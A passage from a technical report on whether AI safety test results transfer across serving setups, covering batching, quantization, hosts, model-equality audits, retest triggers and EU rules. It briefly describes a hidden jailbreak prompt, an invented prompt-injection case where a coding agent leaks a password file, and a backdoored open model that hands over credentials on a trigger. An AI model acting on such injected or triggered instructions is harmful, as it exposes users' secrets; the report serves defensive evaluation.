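Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model does billions of additions for every token, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

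Thinking Machines argues that this variation comes from changes in batch size, which users can neither see nor control. With batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Many people instead blame parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines argues that the kernels that generate text normally combine the cores' results in a fixed order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

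Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In one test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard kernels took 42 with improved batch-invariant ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 requests from 931 to 415 tokens per second. They propose letting the fast kernels generate the reply, then recalculating short stretches of it in a fixed order and regenerating from the first mismatch. With this method, only the requests that need repeatable output take longer.

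Gond and colleagues also compared replies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with and without batching. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but the replies diverged quickly after the first mismatch. In chat models that refuse in their first few words, most of these mismatches would come too late to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Reasoning models may be more susceptible because the choice between refusing and complying can come later in their output.

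### A batching result that shrank under review

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusals. In the first experiment, three small models responded to harmful requests, jailbreaks and bias questions, using greedy decoding at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as controls, and software labeled the replies. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels, so it seemed to be a particular risk to safety.

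One person then read 63 candidate cases and found a real change in behavior in 17. In the other 46, the scoring software had made a mistake, such as misreading a reworded refusal. Correcting these errors lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. That is close to the original rate for capability labels, so most of the apparent gap may have come from the scorer. The corrected rate is approximate because only one person reviewed the cases.

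The gap also disappeared in a larger set of fifteen models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The changes did not generally make the models less safe, since 159 labels went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. The share of safety labels that changed varied widely by model, from 0% to 2.39%. The true rates are probably lower, because these labels came from text-matching rules and did not get the same review by hand.

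The type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile, but the share of replies whose text changed did, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because a reply's label is unlikely to change unless its text does. Counting changed replies is still an easy way to find models that need a closer look.

To find the cause, Kadadekar used vLLM to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiment. The standard kernels reproduced 22 label changes, and the batch-invariant kernels produced none. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 changes, although it covers only one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and three small models.

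Another experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the safety of a model's response. It found no overall effect, but it was too small to detect a shift below 4.7 points. It also confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 labels that changed between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe, so the question is still open.

At a rate of 0.16%, batching would change about one label in a test of 600 prompts, far too few to matter with a margin of 2 points. In the most fragile of the fifteen models, it would change about 14 labels. Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first, because its effects are much larger, and then checking refusals with the batch settings and kernels the product will use. A test that runs only on batch-invariant kernels is easy to repeat but may miss changes that users of the standard kernels would see.

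### Batching and safety classifiers

External safeguards also run on serving software. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and ran them under different serving conditions. Changing the batch shape changed no labels at 32-bit precision, but in a 16-bit format it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points and changed some labels, mainly where the top two classes were nearly tied.

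Padding, the filler that gives all the texts in a batch the same length, had a larger effect. It changed about one label in five in classifiers built on GPT-2, because it shifted the recorded position of every real word. With two newer pretrained models, padding changed no labels.

These classifiers sorted texts by sentiment, emotion or topic, so the numbers may not apply to safety filters. But a filter often blocks a request when its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and a serving change lowers a score from 0.92 to 0.88, the request gets through even though the score still indicates that it is probably harmful. A tester who can see the scores should save them along with the decisions.

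### Random seeds and repeated runs

When a product samples its replies, random choices usually change far more labels than batching does. *The Instability of Safety*, by Erik Larsen, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The table shows the share of prompts for which the five runs did not all get the same label:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
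|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so the first column shows variation from other sources. One source is the arithmetic, which can change the replies. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge also varied, giving different labels to identical Qwen 2.5 replies on 9 prompts.

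These percentages are higher than the churn between two runs. If one run out of five has a different label, two of those runs picked at random disagree only 40% of the time. So Llama's 23.6% at temperature 1 corresponds to churn of 9% to 19%, the range to expect from a null comparison.

The amount of noise also depends on the labels and prompts. Larsen used three labels: refusal, partial answer and compliance. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. This fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable in Llama. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs received the same label, while this happened with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

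The number of replies to collect per prompt depends on the purpose of the test. For Llama at temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority label of the five runs 90.3% of the time, and three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. Both figures are slightly too high because the replies were among the five that determined the label. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This makes sense for finding out how a model handles particular prompts, or whether users can get a harmful answer by retrying. For comparing two average rates, a tester with plenty of suitable prompts would do better to add new ones than to repeat old ones, because new prompts also reduce the error from an unrepresentative set.

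### Hosts that serve the same open model

Many companies sell access to the same open models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the last three months of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a routing service whose team wrote the paper. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. The hosts tended to charge close to the official prices but differed in speed, context limits, supported features and error handling.

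Some of these differences could affect safety. If a host has a shorter context limit, its software might drop the start of a long conversation, including the system prompt. If the host ignores an unsupported setting without returning an error, the model might run at a temperature that nobody tested. A router can send successive requests to different hosts, so one product may run in several configurations. Li and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they caution that their data do not show that the hosts' replies are equally good.

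*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured the quality of replies from 19 versions of gpt-oss-120B offered by various hosts. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam with 30 problems, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The paper's table shows this gap of 9.5 points, or about three problems, but its summary gives 12.5. The six versions labeled as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored an average of 9 points lower than the other 13.

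No published study appears to compare refusals between hosts of the same open weights, so a deployer who wants to know whether a new host changes refusals will have to test it. The nearest evidence is *RefusalBench* (2026), which compared different companies' models on prompts about biological research. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the other providers. *RefusalBench* attributes this difference to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not to the weights alone.

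### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Serving software can also fail without the host noticing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

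Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) shows that a host can unintentionally change a model's output for weeks. The incident concerned quality and is not evidence that Claude became less safe, but a fault that affects which tokens the software picks could also affect refusals.

Intermittent faults are hard to catch with a safety test. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests and turns 10% of the refusals among them into harmful answers. If the model normally refuses nearly all harmful requests, its harmful compliance rate rises by about 1.6 points while the fault is active and doesn't change otherwise. A test with a 2-point margin could easily pass in either case.

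Users can't always tell whether the serving software is at fault. In spring 2026, people again complained that Claude Code had become worse. This time the causes were three changes to the product, and neither the weights nor the API was affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Sending the same prompts through the product and directly to the API would help to distinguish a product change from a fault in the serving software.

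### Detecting a silent change from outside

A host may change the precision, the engine or even the model without telling its customers. Several tests can detect this from the replies alone. In model equality testing, the tester samples replies to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would allow. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the host and the reference is

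average similarity within the host's replies + average similarity within the reference's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

For example, if two replies from the same source match at 10 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 9, the distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 9 = 2. The tester then shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 2 or more, the host's output probably differs from the reference's.

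This test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each. An audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama models in summer 2024.

The test's power can be much lower, however. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found power below 20%, and usually near 5%, against quantized versions of smaller models. The false alarm rate is also 5%, so the test was often useless for detecting them. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different inference software, which could make an honest host look suspicious.

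The rank-based uniformity test needs only one reply per prompt from the host. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They score every reply, including the host's, by how unlikely its tokens are under that copy, then find where the host's reply ranks among the 100. If the host runs the same model, its replies are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster at one end or in the middle, the host is running something different.

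Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 replies from the host for each. They averaged the power over hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to the altered model:

| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 5–13% | 4–16% |
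| Mistral and Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests were good at detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt but poor at detecting 8-bit copies. The rank-based test needs few requests to the host, but for 100 prompts it needs 10,000 replies from the tester's own copy of the model, so it works only for open models that the tester can run. For a closed model, the tester can save replies on the day of the safety test and later use them as the reference for a model equality test.

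*DiFR* (2025) points out that neither test relies on a shared sampling seed. A tester who knows the host's seed and sampling method can check individual tokens instead, but this usually requires the host's cooperation.

A third approach is to fingerprint the model with fixed prompts. *Token Arena* sends 1,024 prompts at temperature 0 and compares the host's probabilities for each token with the reference's. On its 100-point scale, the 8-bit and "Turbo" versions of gpt-oss-120B averaged 92.1 and the others averaged 99.7. The method needs token probabilities, which some hosts don't reveal. A dishonest host could also learn to recognize the fixed prompts and send them to the original model.

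For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools the model chooses. Two choices count as similar only if the model received the same type of prompt and picked the same option, so differences in wording have no effect.

### A changed model is not necessarily a less safe one

A host can pass these tests and still be less safe than the tested configuration. The experiments used ordinary text, such as Wikipedia extracts and everyday chats, and replies of at most 30 or 50 tokens. A host that removed a filter for harmful requests would give the same answers to prompts like these. The tests also don't measure whether the original model was safe.

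A host can also fail the model equality test for a harmless reason. The test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged this version in only 21% of trials. Even a real change in the weights doesn't necessarily affect safety, as with Kaya's 8-bit copies.

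A tester can make a model equality test more relevant to safety by changing the prompts and the measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues note that the measure can be based on whether a reply passes an automatic check. If the prompts are harmful requests and the check is a safety judge, the test compares whether replies are harmful rather than how they are worded. The tester still needs an equivalence test to show that any shift is small.

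### Comparing two hosts

The tester should send the same prompts to the old and new hosts, alternating between them to keep conditions similar. The requests should cover busy and quiet hours on several days, because batch sizes vary and some faults are intermittent. If the product uses a router, the tester should fix the host for each run and test every host the router might choose.

The old host also needs a second run as a null comparison. Here is an invented example with 600 harmful prompts and sampled replies:

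| Comparison | Changed to harmful | Changed to safe | Labels changed | Shift | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old host, run twice | 25 | 23 | 8.0% | +0.3 points | −1.6 to +2.2 |
| Host A and old host | 27 | 24 | 8.5% | +0.5 points | −1.5 to +2.5 |
| Host B and old host | 48 | 12 | 10.0% | +6.0 points | +3.9 to +8.1 |

Host A passes with a margin of 3 points. Host B's churn is only 2 points above the null, but most of its changes are in the harmful direction, and it clearly fails.

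Before attributing the shift to Host B's weights, the tester should read the changed replies and check that the system prompt reaches the model, the template and sampling settings match, and no filter is missing. The tester can also ask what precision the host uses for the weights and the attention cache. If the model is open, the tester can run it locally at that precision to see whether quantization explains the shift.

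## Deciding whether to reuse a result or test again

The interval for host A was entirely inside the 3-point margin and the interval for host B was entirely above it, so both decisions were easy. Often, though, the interval crosses the edge of the margin, and the tester has shown neither a loss nor equivalence. A company that wants to release its product may be tempted to call this a pass.

### Three outcomes

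A comparison can end in three ways:

| Interval for the shift | Example with a 3-point margin | Outcome | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely inside the margin | +0.5 to +2.0 | Transfers | Reuse the old result for this configuration and this kind of harm |
| Entirely beyond the margin | +3.9 to +8.1 | Does not transfer | Repair the configuration and retest it, or drop the old result and evaluate the new configuration by itself |
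| Crosses the edge of the margin | −1.0 to +4.0 | Undecided | Collect more data or run a fresh full test |

The first example shows a real increase, but the tester had decided beforehand to accept one of that size. "Does not transfer" doesn't always mean "unsafe" either, since the harmful compliance rate may have fallen.

If a null comparison fails, or a copy of the model with its refusals removed passes, the test isn't working and the outcome is undecided, whatever the interval. For severe failures, one new failure that the tester can reproduce is enough to conclude "does not transfer". Finding no new severe failures counts in favor of transfer only if the attackers worked as hard on the new configuration as on the old one.

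Treating an undecided result as a pass would reward companies for running small tests. Suppose a new configuration changes a refusal or other safe result into a harmful one on 7% of prompts and does the reverse on 1%, a true increase of 6 points. If a company tolerates an increase of up to 3 points and tests 50 prompts, the result would be undecided about 80% of the time. Counting those results as passes, the company would usually approve a configuration with twice the increase it tolerates.

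Each time the tester collects more data and checks the results again, a bad configuration gets another chance to pass by luck. The tester should plan the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them. With two checks, that means using 95% intervals instead of 90%. If the shift seems close to the margin, a fresh full test is better, because even the largest practical number of prompts may not settle the comparison. In the full test, the tester asks whether the new configuration's own rate is acceptable.

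### Combining results from several tests

Several changes can each pass an equivalence test and still add up to a shift that would fail one. If a company quantizes a model, then changes its prompt, then moves it to a new host, and each step stays within 2 points of the one before, the total shift could be as large as 6 points. The company could limit each step to two thirds of a point to keep the total within 2 points, but each test would then need nine times as many prompts. Comparing the final configuration directly with the original takes far fewer prompts and also covers interactions between the changes, which separate tests can't reveal.

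Averages over several models can hide failures too. When Gringras's harness split questions into parts, sycophancy barely changed on average, although Opus 4.6 got much worse and Llama 4 much better. A company that offers a choice of models should require each one to pass.

No number of undecided results adds up to a pass. A tester can pool data from two small tests of the same configuration if the prompts, judge and settings match, but can't pool data from tests of different configurations. A pass on plain requests doesn't show how a system will respond to determined attackers, as the adaptive attacks on GPT-6 Luna showed.

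### An invented case from start to finish

A company wants to sell a coding assistant. It plans to run a 4-bit copy of an open model in a coding harness on a rented host. The developer tested the 16-bit weights without a harness and reported that 4% of requests for malicious code got a harmful answer. This is the company's record:

| Component | Tested by the developer | Planned product |
|---|---|---|
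| Weights | Release 2.1, signed, 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ copy that the company made from the signed release; checksum and calibration text saved |
| Chat template | Supplied with the release | The same, compared token by token |
| System prompt | None | Harness prompt, version 4.2 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, one reply | The same |
| Harness | None | Coding agent 4.2 with file and command-line tools, limited to 40 steps |
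| Serving stack | Developer's own servers | Rented host; engine version saved, 16-bit attention cache |
| External safeguards | None | None |

The company claims that the share of malicious requests ending in a harmful reply or action will rise by no more than 3 percentage points. It expects about 1,000 such requests a month, so a 3-point rise would mean about 30 more harmful results a month, which it considers tolerable because a person reviews the code before use. It also allows a rise of up to 3 points in refusals of legitimate security work.

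In a pilot with 100 prompts, 5 labels changed. To be cautious, the company plans for 9% churn. It uses 95% intervals because it may check the final comparison twice. It then needs about 785 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that a configuration with no true shift is within the margin. It uses 800, and plans a second round of 1,600 in case the first is inconclusive.

The company can't compare its results directly with the developer's 4% because, as Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on the model, the way testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. So the company runs the original model on its own prompts, and 32 of the 800 requests end in harm. A copy with its refusals removed produces 520 harmful results, so the test can detect a loss of safety. The 4-bit file passes a quick check on ordinary coding tasks.

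The table shows each later configuration compared with the original on the same prompts:

| Configuration | Became harmful | Became safe | Shift, in points | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 17 | 16 | +0.1 | −1.3 to +1.5 | Transfers, as it should |
| 4-bit copy, no harness | 25 | 19 | +0.8 | −0.9 to +2.4 | Transfers |
| 4-bit copy in the harness | 78 | 14 | +8.0 | +5.7 to +10.3 | Does not transfer |
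| 16-bit weights in the harness | 33 | 17 | +2.0 | +0.3 to +3.7 | Undecided |
| 4-bit copy in a repaired harness, 800 new prompts | 26 | 18 | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.6 | Transfers |
| Complete product on the rented host, same 800 new prompts | 32 | 18 | +1.8 | 0.0 to +3.5 | Undecided |
| Complete product, with 1,600 further prompts | 90 | 60 | +1.3 | +0.3 to +2.2 | Transfers |

The third comparison fails. To find out why, the company runs the 16-bit weights in the same harness. Quantization alone added 0.8 points and the harness alone added 2.0, but together they added 8.0 rather than the 2.8 expected from adding the two effects. The company finds in the logs that the harness prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. The 16-bit original usually refused again, while the 4-bit copy often complied.

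The company changes the harness so that a refusal ends the run. It tests the repair on new prompts because it used the old ones to find the problem. One repair and one retest are reasonable, but after ten repairs and retests, a bad version could easily pass by luck alone.

Next, two people attack the repaired product for 20 hours. When they hide an instruction in a code library, the agent sends a password file to an outside address. The 800 harmful requests could not have revealed this vulnerability to prompt injection. The company then blocks all outgoing connections except those to one package server. The same attack now fails, and another 20 hours of new attacks reveal no other severe failure.

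The company now tests the complete product on the rented host for the first time. The first 800 prompts are inconclusive, so it runs the planned second round. Across all 2,400 prompts, the original produces 96 harmful results and the product produces 126. On 800 legitimate security tasks, refusals rise by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5. The attackers also repeat their main attacks on the host without success.

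The company approves the product for this configuration, but only with respect to malicious code. It should quote its own rate of 5.3%, not the developer's 4%, because the increase is real, though tolerable. If the developer also tested the model's advice on self-harm, the company has no evidence that the result transfers, so it has to test that separately in its own configuration or keep the assistant from answering such questions.

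A company with less money could test the complete product first and go back to the separate stages only if it failed.

### Who should test what

The developer, the host and the deployer can each test something the others can't.

| Party | What it should test | What it should give to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The released weights at every precision it publishes, with no system prompt, a typical one and one that discourages caution | Full configuration record, prompts where safe to share, and every reply with its label |
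| Host | Its served version against the developer's reference, after any change of precision, engine, template or filter | Precision of weights and cache, version numbers, and notice before a change |
| Deployer | The complete product, including its prompt, tools, permissions and resistance to attack | Reports of failures to the host and developer |

Microsoft serves DeepSeek-V3.2, a 690-billion-parameter model, on its Foundry platform with 4-bit NVFP4 quantization, and says the goal is to serve it efficiently while preserving output quality. Customers who rely on safety results measured at another precision also need to know whether quantization preserved the model's refusals. Microsoft could answer this for all of them by comparing refusals before and after quantization once.

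Rudzicz, Pelrine and colleagues note that anyone can modify open weights and use them without oversight, so developers cannot test everything people will do with them. The deployer therefore carries much of the responsibility. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, lists integration, access controls, monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content among the jobs an organization takes on when it runs open weights itself. A deployer can pay someone else to run tests, but only the deployer knows the whole configuration.

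### Events that should trigger a new test

The deployer should write the list of triggers when it approves the product, while the assumptions behind the approval are still clear.

| Event | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The checksum of the weights changes, or the host changes the precision of the weights or cache | Paired test of harmful and harmless requests |
| The harness gains a tool, a permission or a longer step limit | Paired test of the complete product and new attacks |
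| An edit to the system prompt affects safety, tone or the limits of the task | Paired test with the deployed prompt |
| The reasoning mode or sampling settings change | Paired test at the new setting |
| A safeguard or fallback model changes | Test of the requests that it handles, and new attacks |
| The engine or hardware changes, with no other difference | Short paired test, extended if the shift exceeds the null |
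| Someone reports a serious failure or publishes a new attack | Reproduce it on the current product |
| The judge changes version | Relabel the saved replies with the new judge |

Settings that look minor can have large effects on safety. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports an adversarial risk score for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, based on 500 dangerous prompts (lower is better). With thinking on, the model scored 25.8 before safety training and 15.3 after. With thinking off, the trained model scored 38.1, so a deployer who turned thinking off to save money could lose more safety than the training had added.

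Hosted products also need a short test on a fixed schedule because a host may not announce its changes. The deployer should compare the results of each run with those from the configuration that passed the full test.

### What existing rules require

The most detailed provisions are in the EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out these commitments on changed configurations:

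| Provision | What developers commit to |
|---|---|
| Glossary, "model" | Treat versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, and assess those that together create the risk, including ones with "limited or no" safeguards |
| Appendix 3.2 | "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)" when they evaluate a model |
| Appendix 3.3 | Assess whether safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure" |
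| Measure 7.2(2) | Describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk "would no longer hold" |
| Measure 7.6 | Update their report to the EU's AI Office if that case "has been materially undermined", for example by "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" or changed integrations |
| Measure 1.2 | Run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points; they need not repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" |

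A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update under Measure 7.6 must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Following Measure 7.2(2) amounts to listing retest triggers in advance.

Under these provisions, a test of the weights is not enough on its own, but they leave a lot to judgment. The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and Measure 7.6 does not include quantization among its examples. A developer and the AI Office could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a 4-bit copy needs a new assessment.

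Appendix 2.2 comes closest to an equivalence test. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on light benchmarks are no higher "within a negligible margin of error", and no known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, so an undecided result should not count as a pass.

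The benchmark condition concerns capabilities, so a damaged 4-bit copy could meet it by becoming less capable, even if it also refused less. The last condition would exclude that copy only if someone had run a safety test and found the lost refusals. The reference model must have completed the code's full assessment, which limits long chains of comparisons. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared can also serve as the reference, even if it never had that assessment.

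The chapter is also relevant only to a small number of providers, according to the European Commission. The drafters assumed about 5 to 15 in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, so the company in the invented case would almost certainly fall outside it. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, with an extra year for models released before August 2025.

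Measure 7.1(4)(d) requires developers to give the AI Office "the system prompt". GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking that this includes the prompts for all of a developer's own systems that use the model. That reading makes sense given how much the claude.ai prompt changed Anthropic's results, but it would not cover prompts that customers write.

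Developers' own frameworks also tie risk to deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assesses whether severe harms could occur "in the context of deployment" and takes the company's safeguards into account, so a favorable assessment no longer applies if somebody removes those safeguards. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the EU code and a California law. OpenAI now considers its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

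The most relevant guidance for ordinary deployers is the paper on open-weight models that Microsoft and NVIDIA released in October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), presents it as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports the paper's point that compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its task performance intact. This fits Kadadekar's results with quality scores. Once an organization holds the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", so the organization may have to supply its own.

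The guidance also tells organizations to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. If there is no signature, they should record the file's integrity as an open risk. This matters because a paired test could miss a backdoor. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small open model. When the model ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI and its input contained the trigger, it handed over a project's credentials. If the test prompts didn't include the trigger, a comparison of refusals could have led to a verdict of "transfers". Like a checksum, a signature doesn't show whether the publisher's weights are safe.

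### Whether testing every configuration is affordable

If a host offers 3 precisions and 4 engine settings, and its customers use 5 system prompts and 4 harnesses, there are 240 possible configurations. Testing each one with 800 prompts would take 192,000 runs, and a new harness version could make many of the results out of date. Agent runs are also slow, and hiring skilled attackers is expensive. If regulators required all this, small companies might give up on open models or test too carelessly to get useful results.

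This is a sound argument against testing every combination, but most deployers have only a few to test. In the invented case, the paired tests and their controls total 12,000 runs, 5,600 of them in the harness. If each harness run costs 20 cents, the harness runs cost $1,120 in total. Labeling 12,000 replies at the price Kadadekar paid would cost about $26, though agents' logs would cost more because they are longer. The hours spent on attacks are probably the largest expense.

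Smaller tests can catch the worst failures. In the invented case, a test with only 200 prompts and a 90% interval would have shown the failed harness to be unsafe to transfer about 70% of the time, and would almost never have passed it. A company can use a short test to reject bad configurations and then run the large test only on the configuration it intends to release.

The company can also test more where the risk is greater, based on the size of the change and the severity of the possible harm. A new set of tools or a model quantized to 2 bits should get a full test, while a minor update to the inference engine may need only a short one.

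Hosts and developers with many customers can also test the worst configuration they permit, with the lowest precision, no protective prompt, the most powerful tools and the fewest safeguards. If its harm rate is below an absolute limit, the others are probably acceptable too. But nobody may know which configuration is worst. In the chemistry tests, the harness that did the most damage under direct requests was often not the worst under adaptive attack. Hosts and developers should therefore test several likely candidates and a few random combinations, and permit fewer combinations if they can't test enough of them.

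Shared tests could lower the cost further. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has released Model Risk Bench, a set of common risk definitions, evaluation methods and training techniques that builds on its work with Microsoft. Users evaluate a model, add protections and then evaluate it again. Companies don't have to write their own tests, but each still has to run them on its own configuration. Repairing a model can also be cheap. Scale AI trained another Nemotron model to decline requests for inappropriate profiling of people, which raised its refusal rate from 8% to 59%. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

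The objection is strongest for rare, catastrophic harms, for which money is better spent on attacks that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones than on more prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one. Two independent failed attempts then reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 81. If the attack instead works 85% of the time on safe systems, five failed attempts reduce the odds by a factor of only about 8. It is hard to find an attack whose success rates on safe and unsafe systems are known and far apart, especially for harms that nobody has yet seen.

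Some deployers will still be unable to run an adequate test. They can remove tools, require a person to approve risky actions or choose a configuration that somebody else has tested. If they go ahead anyway, they should state that the safety result comes from a different configuration and that they don't know whether it holds for theirs.
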